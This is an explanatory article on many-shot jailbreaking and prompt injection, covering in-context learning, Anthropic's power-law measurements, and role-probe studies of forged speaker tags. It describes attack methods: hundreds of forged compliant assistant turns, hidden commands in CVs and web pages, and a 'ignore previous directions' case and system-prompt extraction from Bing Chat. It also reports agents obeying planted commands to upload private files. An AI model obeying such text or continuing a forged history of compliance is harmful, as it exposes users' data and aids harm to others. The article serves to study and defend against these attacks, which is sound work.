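# Prompt injection by example: how patterns in a prompt can teach a language model harmful behaviour

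## How a prompt can teach a model, and what safety training adds

A large language model can learn a task from worked examples in its prompt. People often use this ability, for instance by pasting in a few old summaries to get new ones in the same house style. An attacker can also use it by filling a prompt with examples of an assistant answering requests it ought to refuse. The model may then answer the next such request too, although nobody has altered the model and the prompt may contain no instruction to misbehave. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the version of this attack that uses a large number of examples and called it many-shot jailbreaking.

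### One stream of text

A language model continues text. Developers train it on a huge collection of writing, and the training adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour) so that it gives a higher probability to whatever came next in that writing. The finished model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every possible next token:

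$$P_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. To produce a reply, the surrounding software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

*Chat templates*, a programmers' guide from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, stresses that chat models work in the same way. Training on the big collection yields a "base" model, which developers then fine-tune, or train further, on conversations. A conversation still reaches the model as one sequence, with special markers, the role tags, to show where each message begins and who wrote it. If the software leaves out the tag that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. OpenAI (2024) describes its own models similarly, saying that they can continue any text but have been fine-tuned on conversations to play one participant,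 the assistant.

The usual roles are system (standing instructions from the application's developer), user, assistant, and tool (web pages, files and other material the model fetches). Each has a different level of authority. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), system prompts outrank user messages, and the model should use tool output as information but not follow instructions in it.

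The ranking comes from training. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes what a model learns about each role. System text in the training data never asks for anything bad, and the model is rewarded for obeying it. User and tool text can contain anything, including typos, rudeness and harmful requests. Assistant text is usually the model's own well-behaved output, and it is the part that training optimises. A model therefore probably gets little practice with bad assistant turns that it should not continue.

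Nothing in the model's design enforces the tags. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) write in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that "everything is just text", and that any input token can in principle influence every output token. Ye and colleagues found that models identify the speaker more by a passage's style than by its tag.

The context window, the largest input a model can process at once, limits how much text fits into the stream. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) puts its size at the start of 2023 at around 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. Windows of a million tokens are now common. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists that size for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a full window holds something like 2,500 pages. An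 attacker may now have room for thousands of examples, up from a handful in early 2023.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to perform a new task, or improve at a familiar one, using only information in the prompt. In Ackerman and Panickssery's example, the model sees a list of English words paired with their French equivalents, then translates the next English word without being asked to. Each pair is called a demonstration, or shot. In the notation above, ordinary training changes $\theta$, whereas in-context learning changes only what is to the right of the bar, so the model returns to its old behaviour when given a new prompt without the demonstrations.

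The translation example leaves something unclear. The model could translate before it saw the prompt, so perhaps the pairs only indicated which of its existing skills to use. To find out whether a prompt can install a rule that goes against what the model learned earlier, researchers swap labels. The task is to mark film reviews as positive (POS) or negative (NEG), and in every demonstration the label is the wrong one. With made-up reviews, such a prompt looks like this:

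| Review | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|
| A warm, funny film with a perfect ending. | NEG |
| Two hours of my life that I will never get back. | POS |
| The best thing I have seen all year. | (the model fills this in) |

Based on the meaning of the words, the last label should be POS, but the examples consistently swap the labels, so following them gives NEG. The swap is a harmless rule that can be learned from the examples.

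Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this test on six two-way classification tasks, with 16 demonstrations for each label. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the swapped labels in the prompt would score low. One of OpenAI's larger models of the time, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% accuracy with correct demonstrations to 22.5% with swapped ones. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%. Small models' accuracy barely changed. The original GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing, which means that the examples had weakened the old rule without teaching the new one. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override earlier learning.

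Later results make the dividing line look less sharp. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models learn swapped labels at rates well above chance, but that their performance levels off below what they reach with normal labels, even when demonstrations fill the context window. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that small models cannot learn swapped labels at all. On one set of film reviews, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 92.5% after eight correct demonstrations and 47.4%, close to chance, after eight swapped ones.

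Eight examples is not many, though. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave the same model sentences from financial news whose three labels they had consistently shuffled. The model did come to use the shuffled labels, but it needed substantially more demonstrations than for the other behaviours they tried. Krishna Kumar's "cannot" should therefore probably read "cannot from eight examples". A prompt's effect depends on how many examples it contains, so an experiment that uses only a few will miss a good deal of it.

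Training also affects the outcome, which matters a lot for safety. Wei and colleagues repeated their tests with the labels "foo" and "bar", which have no prior meaning, so the model had to learn a new rule without overcoming an old one. They compared Google's PaLM models with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. The instruction-tuned models were better at learning foo and bar but worse at learning the swapped labels. Their accuracy on the swap never fell below chance, while plain PaLM's fell to 31%.

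*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that models can regain the ability to follow swapped labels after losing it through instruction tuning. They regained it through further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels, even though that training included no swapped labels. Developers can apparently make a model rely more on the prompt or more on its earlier learning, and sometimes do so unintentionally.

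### Refusal as a learned mapping

Safety training comes after general training and teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers use several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model good replies and adjust its weights to make such replies more likely. In preference optimisation, they use pairs of replies and adjust the weights to favour the better reply in each pair. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring ones more likely.

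A model can learn to be helpful without learning to refuse harmful requests. For the experiments in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) generated the harmful demonstrations with a "helpful-only" model, which developers had tuned to follow instructions but had given no harmlessness training.

Safety training teaches a model which kinds of response to give to which kinds of request. The model learns to answer a question about bread with a recipe and to politely refuse a question about making a weapon. It learns this from many example requests and responses, not from a rule written in code, much as it learned to connect a glowing review with the word "positive". Demonstrations in a prompt are also requests and responses, and they can work against a refusal just as reviews with swapped labels work against the ordinary meaning of POS.

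The taught mapping is the rule, implied by the demonstrations, that links each kind of request to a kind of response. In many-shot jailbreaking, the demonstrations form an invented dialogue in which an assistant readily answers requests it should refuse, and the attacker's real request comes at the end. A safety-trained model still refuses that request after a few such exchanges, but often answers it after a few hundred. The invented assistant is otherwise fluent, polite, relevant and helpful, so its mapping differs from the model's own only on requests that safety training taught the model to refuse. Demonstrations can also teach other mappings. In one setting that Anil and colleagues tested, the assistant answered innocent questions with insults.

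The comparison with swapped labels is useful but not exact. Swapped labels contradict the model's earlier learning on every item, while the mapping taught by the prompt contradicts it on only one class of requests, and the answers it teaches are the sort that a helpful-only model gives anyway. Anwar and colleagues also point out that safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the general training before it. Both points suggest that a prompt should override a refusal more easily than the meaning of "positive".

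Bigelow and colleagues found a little evidence for that. Besides the sentiment task, they used demonstrations to give Llama 3.1 various personas, including a psychopathic one of a kind that safety training normally suppresses. The model adopted the personas after far fewer examples than it needed to learn the shuffled labels. But the comparison is loose, because the persona questions had yes-or-no answers and the sentiment task had three labels.

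The term "jailbreak" comes from computer security. Here it means any input that makes a model produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. The attacker is typically the user, who is trying to get around restrictions set by the model's developer.

A prompt injection gets a model to give untrusted text the authority of a more trusted source. For example, an agent might read a web page that contains a hidden instruction and follow it. Researchers disagree about whether the term also covers a set of examples that contains no instruction.

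### Some vocabulary for the inside of a model

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back in, so later layers can use what earlier layers added. The running list for one token position is called the residual stream. Activations are the numbers a model computes for a particular input. They change with the prompt, while the weights stay the same.

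An attention head is a component within a layer that moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. In the film review example, heads are an obvious way the labels in the demonstrations could affect the final label, but not the only possible one. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested, including some with a different design, could learn tasks with flipped labels from the prompt, although models with attention gained the most as the number of examples grew.

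Because activations are numbers, researchers can also change them while the model runs, a technique called activation steering. If $v$ is the list of activations at some point in the model and $d$ is a direction associated with some concept, they can replace $v$ with $v + m \cdot d$, where $m$ sets the strength, and observe how the output changes. Steering can shift a model's persona or how readily it refuses without changing the prompt or the weights.

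### Where researchers disagree

Researchers agree that demonstrations can move a model away from its safety training, but it is less clear what the model learns from them. It could be a general readiness to comply, the content of the answers, or something as shallow as their format and length. A prompt full of long, compliant, harmful answers supplies all of these together.

Researchers also explain the mechanism in different ways. Bigelow and colleagues treat each demonstration as evidence about which behaviour the text calls for, and the model combines this evidence roughly according to Bayes' rule. Other researchers look for attention heads that find an earlier, similar passage and copy what followed it. The two accounts may be compatible, since the first describes what the model computes and the second describes the parts that compute it.

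Published results conflict on whether training can remove the weakness. Anil and colleagues found that safety training, even when aimed at this attack, forced the attacker to use a longer prompt but did not prevent the attack at all prompt lengths. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned a smaller model on examples of the attack followed by proper refusals, and report that adding more demonstrations then had much less effect.

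Anthropic had more success with classifying and modifying the prompt before it reaches the model, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Anil and colleagues suspect that the attack uses the same mechanism that lets a model learn French vocabulary or a house style from examples. If so, blocking the attack without damaging this useful ability may be hard, and it is an open question whether the prompt's text is enough to distinguish the attack from ordinary learning or whether a defence has to read the model's activations.

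## What many-shot experiments measured

Most of the experimental evidence on how examples override safety training comes from *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, by Anil and colleagues. The paper extended earlier work that used much shorter prompts.

### A handful of examples

In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) put 1 to 20 harmful demonstrations before a harmful request and counted how often the model complied. (This lead author is not the Wei who led the swapped-label tests.) They took the requests from AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions. In a later revision of the paper, GPT-4 complied with none of the requests after one demonstration, 1% after five, 46% after ten and 81% after twenty. The 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 complied with none after one demonstration and 58% after ten, the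 most its context window could hold.

The demonstrations came from the same set as the test requests, which may have increased compliance. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, GPT-4 complied with 11% of requests when given no demonstrations and 65% when given twenty. The rate was still rising at twenty, so longer prompts were an obvious next step.

### Hundreds of examples

Anil and colleagues combined hundreds of harmful demonstrations, in random order, into an invented dialogue and sent it to the model as a single query. An attacker would have needed API access to do the same, because the ChatGPT and Claude websites did not let users insert an invented conversation history.

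The experiments tested three kinds of behaviour. One set of requests asked for things that AI companies' usage policies forbid: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and help with regulated goods and services. A second set contained yes-or-no questions about unpleasant personality traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The third tested insults, using 568 innocent questions, including one about Cantonese opera, and demonstrations written so that the assistant answered such questions with abuse.

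Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. To judge whether it had refused, the researchers used a classifier that agreed with human labels about 98% of the time. These are the rates at which Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to the policy-breaking requests, rounded to whole numbers above 1%:

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Regulated |
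|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 6% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

The number of demonstrations an attacker needs clearly depends on the behaviour. When Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, the attack's success rate for insults passed 50% after only about 8 demonstrations and 90% after 256. But the model still refused most violent or hateful requests even after 205 demonstrations. Their summary that the attack does not work at all with 5 demonstrations and works consistently with 256 therefore oversimplifies the results a bit.

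The attack's success also depends on the model. GPT-4 complied with nearly half of the AdvBench requests after ten demonstrations, while Claude 2.0 complied with at most 6% in any category after sixteen. The requests were different, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that Anil and colleagues generalized too far when they concluded that the safety training of the time was good enough against short versions of the attack and failed only against long ones.

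The researchers also put the psychopathy questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. About 128 demonstrations were enough to make all five models give psychopathic answers nearly 100% of the time. These answers are probably easy to induce, though, because the model only has to change a "no" to a "yes" or the reverse, whereas a policy-breaking request requires a whole page of text that safety training taught it to withhold.

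A separate part of the team, using its own code, repeated the attack on HarmBench. After 128 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of 200 requests. The best other attack that HarmBench's creators had tried on that model succeeded on 2%. So the effect does not depend on the team's own set of questions. But the researchers published no error bars, and most of the code and data belong to Anthropic, so outsiders cannot check the finer details.

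### The power law

A compliance rate close to zero is a poor measure of small effects. Claude 2.0 complied with none of the violent or hateful requests after one, two or four demonstrations. The extra demonstrations may have had no effect, or one too small to detect in a few hundred attempts.

To see small effects, Anil and colleagues took harmful answers written in advance and calculated the probability that the model would give exactly those answers. They then took minus the logarithm of each probability and averaged over many requests. The result is the negative log-likelihood, and a lower value means that the harmful answer is more likely. For all three kinds of behaviour, it followed a power law:

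$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ demonstrations})\big] = C\,n^{-a} + K$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $C$, $a$ and $K$ are constants that the researchers fit to the data. $K$ is a floor, which the curve approaches as the prompt gets longer. If $K$ is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log(\text{negative log-likelihood}) = \log C - a \log n$$

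and this is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. $C$ fixes where the line starts, so it is called the intercept. The exponent $a$ is the steepness of the line, or how quickly the model learns from additional demonstrations.

Some invented constants make this easier to follow. Suppose that $C = 8$, $a = 0.5$ and $K = 0$. The negative log-likelihood is then 8 divided by the square root of $n$, which gives 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 at 4, 16, 64 and 256 demonstrations. To turn a value into a probability, raise $e$ to minus that value. A value of 4 corresponds to a probability of $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, and a value of 0.5 to 61%. (Because the law averages logarithms, these are geometric means over the requests, not ordinary averages.)

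Now suppose that a developer can make one improvement to this imaginary model, either doubling $C$ or halving $a$:

| Demonstrations | Original ($C=8$, $a=0.5$) | $C$ doubled ($C=16$, $a=0.5$) | $a$ halved ($C=8$, $a=0.25$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 (1.8%) | 8 (0.03%) | 5.7 (0.3%) |
| 16 | 2 (13.5%) | 4 (1.8%) | 4 (1.8%) |
| 64 | 1 (37%) | 2 (13.5%) | 2.8 (5.9%) |
| 256 | 0.5 (61%) | 1 (37%) | 2 (13.5%) |

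Doubling $C$ protects better than halving $a$ against prompts with fewer than 16 demonstrations. Beyond 16, halving $a$ is better, and its advantage grows with the number of demonstrations. An attacker needs $(C/L)^{1/a}$ demonstrations to reach a given level $L$. Doubling $C$ multiplies that number by $2^{1/a}$, which is 4 in this example, whereas halving $a$ squares it. An attacker who wants the 61% chance needs 256 demonstrations against the original model, 1,024 if $C$ doubles and 65,536 if $a$ halves.

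Anil and colleagues' longest prompts on the policy-breaking requests had 205 demonstrations in nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 tokens each. At that rate, 1,024 demonstrations would take about 350,000 tokens, which fits easily into a million-token context window, and the 65,536 demonstrations would take about 22 million. The exponent therefore matters a great deal to anyone who wants a model to be safe at every prompt length, so it was discouraging that safety training mostly changed the intercept. Raising the floor would also help, since with $K = 2$ the probability could not exceed 13.5% at any prompt length.

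Converting the law's negative log-likelihood to a percentage makes sense for a yes-or-no question, where the whole answer is one word. For a longer answer, the calculation covers every word of one particular text, and the negative log-likelihood runs into the hundreds. The probability of that exact text is then practically zero even when the model complies with a third of the requests, because it can comply in many other wordings. The curve therefore shows how far the prompt has moved the model towards a certain kind of answer, but it doesn't give the compliance rate.

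The law is also less reliable for very short prompts. Anil and colleagues describe the intercept as the likelihood of a harmful answer with no demonstrations, but the formula has no finite value at $n = 0$, and $C + K$ is the value at $n = 1$. In an appendix they try a version that replaces $n$ with $1 + n/n_c$, where $n_c$ is another constant. This curve levels off for short prompts and fits the psychopathy results well even at small $n$. They acknowledge that it might fit well only because it has one more constant to adjust.

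### Harmless tasks and larger models

If many-shot jailbreaking works through ordinary in-context learning, learning harmless tasks should follow a similar curve. Anil and colleagues tested this on six sets of ordinary questions, including TriviaQA (general knowledge), LogiQA (logic puzzles) and CommonsenseQA. As they added demonstrations, the negative log-likelihood of the desired answers again fell along a power law. They call this "some evidence" that the mechanisms are related.

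The result seems to be some evidence against the idea that jailbreaking by example is a peculiar failure with a pattern of its own. But different mechanisms can produce the same curve. The paper's appendix shows this with a simplified model of attention, whose output should follow a power law for two separate reasons. Averaging over more examples reduces random variation, and a longer prompt draws attention away from the token that marks its start.

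The comparison between harmless and harmful learning has other weaknesses. The harmless tasks ran on the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, so both the task and the training differed. None of the six tasks used reversed labels, either. Film reviews with swapped labels would have been a closer match, because those demonstrations, like the harmful ones, have to overcome something the model learned earlier.

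The researchers next compared Claude 2.0 models of different sizes, labelled only from "tiny" to "huge" and all trained with reinforcement learning. Larger models had larger exponents and so needed fewer demonstrations to reach the same likelihood of a harmful answer. Anthropic's summary suggests that this is because larger models tend to be better at in-context learning in general. The swapped-label tests are consistent with this, since the large models were also the ones that followed the examples there.

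I would expect a shared mechanism to make size matter in the same way for harmless tasks, and here the evidence is mixed.

In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, the results on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics) fit a law whose exponent does not depend on model size. Larger models did better at every prompt length but did not learn faster from additional examples. The same law did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions. This difference counts slightly against the view that harmful and harmless learning are one process, although the two findings on size come from different model families.

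Larger models are not always more vulnerable. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) gives attack success rates for several sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. In one group of results, the rate for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model ranged from 22% to 83% across test conditions, while the rate for the 72-billion-parameter version never exceeded 17%. Size may well speed up learning when all else is equal, but other differences between released models can easily outweigh its effect.

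### Changed tags and missing topics

A monitor could look for prompts with hundreds of user and assistant tags, so Anil and colleagues tried other formats on the insult test. They swapped the user and assistant tags, translated the tags into another language, or wrote "Question" and "Answer" instead. These changes moved the intercept but had little effect on the slope. If anything, the unusual formats made the attack work better, possibly because safety training had not covered them.

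The researchers also tested how a model handles unfamiliar tags by replacing "user" and "assistant" with "banana" and "orange" in ordinary conversations. They had already used other conversations to calculate the direction in the model's activations that distinguishes a user tag from an assistant tag. Over the first few exchanges, the activations for "banana" moved towards the user end of this direction and those for "orange" towards the assistant end. This happened even when the conversation opened with an "orange" message, which initially put the two tags at the wrong ends.

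A model can therefore work out which speaker is which from the prompt alone, so an explanation of many-shot jailbreaking cannot depend on the exact tags. The equal slopes suggest that the tags do not affect how fast the model learns the behaviour. This evidence is weaker because it comes from one set of questions and the curves have no error bars. The banana experiment also only observed the activations, and did not alter them to see whether the model's behaviour would change.

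The choice of topics mattered more. To elicit deception, the researchers tried one prompt with demonstrations only from the discrimination category and another with demonstrations from every category except deception. The discrimination prompt failed, but the mixed prompt worked about as well as one with demonstrations of deception. For most of the other target categories, leaving out the target topic weakened the attack, but the rate of harmful answers still rose with more demonstrations.

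The mixed prompt contained no demonstrations from the target category, so this result is good evidence that the model does not simply reuse answers from the prompt. It seems to pick up a broader rule, and how broad depends on the range of the examples. A sensible reader would treat the examples the same way, since a hundred examples about one subject are little evidence of what the assistant would do with another.

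The discrimination prompt may have failed for other reasons. A mixture of several categories is more likely to include something close to the target, so similarity to the target could matter as much as variety. The form of the answers may also have mattered. The paper's sample answer on discrimination is an argument in prose, while its sample answers for the other categories are numbered steps. If that is typical, the discrimination prompt taught the model to write a different kind of text as well as to discuss a different subject.

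In the HarmBench experiment, the attack worked better when all the demonstrations came from the same category as the request, especially when there were few demonstrations, but it also worked without this match. A close match in topic seems to reduce the number of examples the attacker needs.

### Measurements on newer models

Developers have long since replaced all five models that Anil and colleagues compared. The effect also appears in later experiments, mostly on small open models. Ackerman and Panickssery found the same power law in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct, though this check is not fully independent because Panickssery also worked on the original paper.

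Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested many-shot prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Llama and Qwen models, they also recorded the activations for a fixed harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful demonstrations. They plotted these on two axes chosen beforehand to capture the difference between ordinary harmful and harmless requests. The fixed request lay among the harmful ones after one demonstration and moved closer to the harmless ones with each increase, until it lay among them after 16.

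This steady drift fits the smooth curves of the power law better than a sudden switch would. Its cause remains unclear, because a long dialogue with a compliant assistant might shift the activations whatever the topic. Sixteen demonstrations also shifted these small models substantially, while Claude 2.0 still refused at least 94% of the requests in every category after the same number.

There appears to be no published curve for the latest large models to compare with those from 2024. Developers usually describe their safety tests in a system card, a long report that accompanies a new model. The abstract of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card (Anthropic, 2026) lists tests of safeguards, honesty, user wellbeing and sabotage, among others, but does not mention many-shot prompts. The safeguard tests could include them, but knowing that would not give us the curve's intercept or exponent.

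The protection around a model has also changed. Anthropic announced in April 2024 that it had added mitigations to its systems. An attack that works on the model alone may therefore fail against the service people use, so the percentages for Claude 2.0 are a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve today.

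## How a taught pattern differs from an injected command

Most security work on prompt injection deals with text that tells the model to do something, such as a command hidden in an email that an AI agent reads. The demonstrations in a many-shot prompt do not have to include any such command. Whether many-shot jailbreaking counts as prompt injection depends partly on the definition and partly on how models work out who is speaking.

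### Commands hidden in data

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3 on Twitter. In one, the prompt asked for a translation from English into French, but the text to translate contained an instruction to ignore those directions and output a joke phrase, and GPT-3 did so. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) described the experiments in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and named the trick "prompt injection".

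The name "prompt injection" alludes to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. If a careless website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, a visitor can type a command of their own and the database may run it. Hackaday (2022) pointed out that many security exploits work by getting a system to treat a user's data as an instruction. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never interprets it as one. But in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, published four days after his first post, Willison (2022) admitted that he did not know how to reliably stop the new attack.

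In December 2025, David C, technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. A database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C prefers to call the model a confused deputy, a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but language models are "inherently confusable", in David C's phrase, so developers can only reduce the risk.

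Official definitions vary in breadth. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits how untrusted input is combined with a prompt from someone more trusted, such as the application's designer. David C's definition is similar but places more of the blame on developers, who combine the two kinds of text and then rely on the response as if there were a firm boundary between the two.

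The broadest definition comes from the security foundation OWASP (2026), which published a new edition of its top ten risks for language-model applications in August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the new edition says prompt injection occurs when input from anyone, including a legitimate user, alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Taken literally, this covers an innocent user's odd question that confuses a chatbot. SC Media reports that OWASP's 2023 definition was narrower and closely tied to jailbreaks.

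NIST and OWASP distinguish direct from indirect injection. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person using the system. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions by telling it to ignore them and then asking what was at the beginning of the document. In an indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the system but controls something it will read. David C's example is a job applicant who adds invisible text to a CV, ordering the recruiter's model to approve the application. NIST observes that the victim is often the system's user. A planted email could make an assistant forward the user's private mail to the attacker.

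Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition of OWASP's list. The 2026 ranking was based three quarters on a vote of practitioners and one quarter on a record of 7,714 incidents. Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests, explains in its guide to the list that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting the attack so hard that few clean cases reach the public databases. That may be right, although the count would also be low if practitioners had overestimated the danger.

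### Teaching models to rank their sources

Developers have tried to train models to observe a boundary that their design lacks. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to respect the ranking of roles, known as the instruction hierarchy. A model that had learned this hierarchy properly would treat the hidden command in the CV as part of the CV and score the applicant on experience.

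Ye and colleagues describe two ways a model might resist an injected command. It could recognise that the text is tool output and ignore any command in it, whatever the wording. Or it could have memorised what attacks usually look like and, for example, refuse to upload a file of secrets because similar requests appeared in training. Only the first way would protect a model against an attack that nobody had anticipated.

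The results so far look more like memorisation. When Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary fake user command in a web page, most of the models they tested obeyed it at most 2% of the time, though a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, obeyed it 26% of the time. But they also cite work in which human attackers who could keep adapting almost always got past models with near-perfect benchmark scores eventually. In other studies, moving instructions from one role to another often left the output unchanged.

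### Commands and examples side by side

| | Injected command | Taught pattern |
|---|---|---|
| What the text contains | An instruction to the model | Requests paired with responses, perhaps with no instruction |
| Typical length | A sentence or two | A handful to hundreds of demonstrations |
| How the effect grows | The model obeys or ignores the command | Each extra demonstration makes the behaviour more likely |
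| Usual author | A third party, or the user if the injection is direct | The user |
| Usual victim | The person the agent works for | People whom the harmful answer could hurt |
| What a detector could look for | Commands where there should only be data | Long runs of question and answer, or harmful content in the answers |

The third row makes the effect of a command look more sudden than it is. In a single run, an agent either uploads the file or does not, but over many runs the success rate depends heavily on how the attacker frames the command. A single reply to a many-shot prompt is also either a refusal or not. But an attacker using demonstrations can strengthen the effect just by adding more of the same kind, while an attacker using a command has no equally obvious way to strengthen it.

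A taught pattern can also be easier to block because it is longer. An applicant can hide a one-sentence command in a CV, but 128 demonstrations as long as Anil and colleagues' policy-breaking ones come to more than 43,000 tokens, and a recruiter's software could reject a CV of that size on length alone.

A detector built for commands would probably miss most taught patterns. NIST lists filtering instructions out of third-party data as one defence, but a set of demonstrations may not contain any instructions. Blocking known phrases is unreliable even against commands because, as David C warns, attackers can rephrase them in endless ways. A classifier for harmful content could flag a prompt full of weapons advice, but it would be unlikely to flag an injected command that politely asks the model to forward an email.

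Film reviews with swapped labels would get past both detectors, because each item is only a review with the wrong label and the rule becomes visible only across several reviews. To catch taught patterns in general, a detector would have to work out which mapping the examples imply and whether the application's developer would want it.

### Jailbreak or injection

In most many-shot attacks, the user writes the demonstrations, asks the final question and wants the answer, so nobody is hijacking someone else's agent. NIST would call this a jailbreak, which it classes as a direct prompting attack, and would call the attacker's aim misuse enablement. It keeps the term direct prompt injection for users who add their own instructions to more trusted ones, such as a system prompt. In Anil and colleagues' experiments, the demonstrations overcame safety training, which is in the model's weights, and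 the prompt didn't need to contain a trusted instruction for them to override.

The terms are also worth separating because the remedies differ. If a model always knew where each piece of text came from, it could ignore every command in a web page. This would not stop a many-shot jailbreak, because users are allowed to make requests and give examples. The model would have to refuse based on what the answer would contain.

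According to Respan, OWASP treats jailbreaking as a subset of direct injection. That follows from its definition, which depends only on whether the model's behaviour departs from what the developer intended. So the category covers attacks both by a user who wants a forbidden answer and by a stranger who wants the user's files, but a developer would deal with the two differently.

Ye and colleagues group the attacks together because they define prompt injection as low-privilege content taking on the authority of a higher-privilege role. This definition doesn't cover every jailbreak, but they include many-shot jailbreaking because it uses forged assistant turns to fake a history of compliance. An assistant tag marks text as the model's own earlier output, which it can rely on and continue, so a user who successfully forges such turns gives their text an authority that user text does not have.

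This argument works only if models are bad at telling real assistant turns from forged ones. In their main experiments, Ye and colleagues therefore examine how a model represents who is speaking.

### Role probes

In real conversations, users mostly ask questions and assistants mostly answer them. A classifier trained on the model's activations from these conversations to tell user text from assistant text might therefore learn to recognise questions and learn nothing about tags.

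Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by using text from ordinary web pages. They wrapped each passage in five different tags in turn: system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning (the working-out that many models write before they answer). They ran the model on all five versions and recorded its activations at each token. Then they trained a linear classifier, called a role probe, to predict from those activations which tag surrounded the token. The five versions contained the same words, so the probe could succeed only by picking up the effect of the tag. For a token $t$ with activations $h_t$, the probe gives a probability for each role, for instance

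$$\text{reasoning score}(t) = P(\text{reasoning} \mid h_t)$$

They tested the probe on a short conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b as the model. When every tag was correct, the reasoning passages had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's. The probe therefore worked on dialogue, although its training data had included none.

Next they removed all the tags. The reasoning passages still averaged 83%, whereas a probe that responded only to tags should have scored them much lower. Finally they wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, but the reasoning passages scored 85% again, and their user score was only 2%.

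The effect also occurs outside reasoning and in more than one conversation. Ye and colleagues relabelled the users' text in 200 real conversations as tool output, which imitates a command hidden in a web page. In four open models, the relabelled text still had an average user score of 76% to 88% and an average tool score of no more than 20%.

Tags change the model's activations, since otherwise the probe could not have learned to detect them from web text. Style changes the activations in the same direction, and more strongly. The model may still have a record of the true tag elsewhere in its activations, where this probe would not find it, so the experiments do not show that models ignore tags.

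Ye and colleagues then tested whether the scores predict what an agent does. They wrote 212 templates around one fixed command to upload a private file. Some templates stated that the text came from the user, and others imitated the chat format of a different model. The researchers placed the templates in randomly chosen web pages, asked an agent to summarise each page, and measured the user score of the command itself. Over 1,000 trials, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the score was in the lowest band and 70% when it was in the highest.

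Templates that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. A claim in plain text, which any attacker can type, was apparently enough to change how the model represented the speaker. Ye and colleagues' own attack imitates a model's reasoning, and its success rate fell from 61% to 10% when they rewrote the same argument in a different style.

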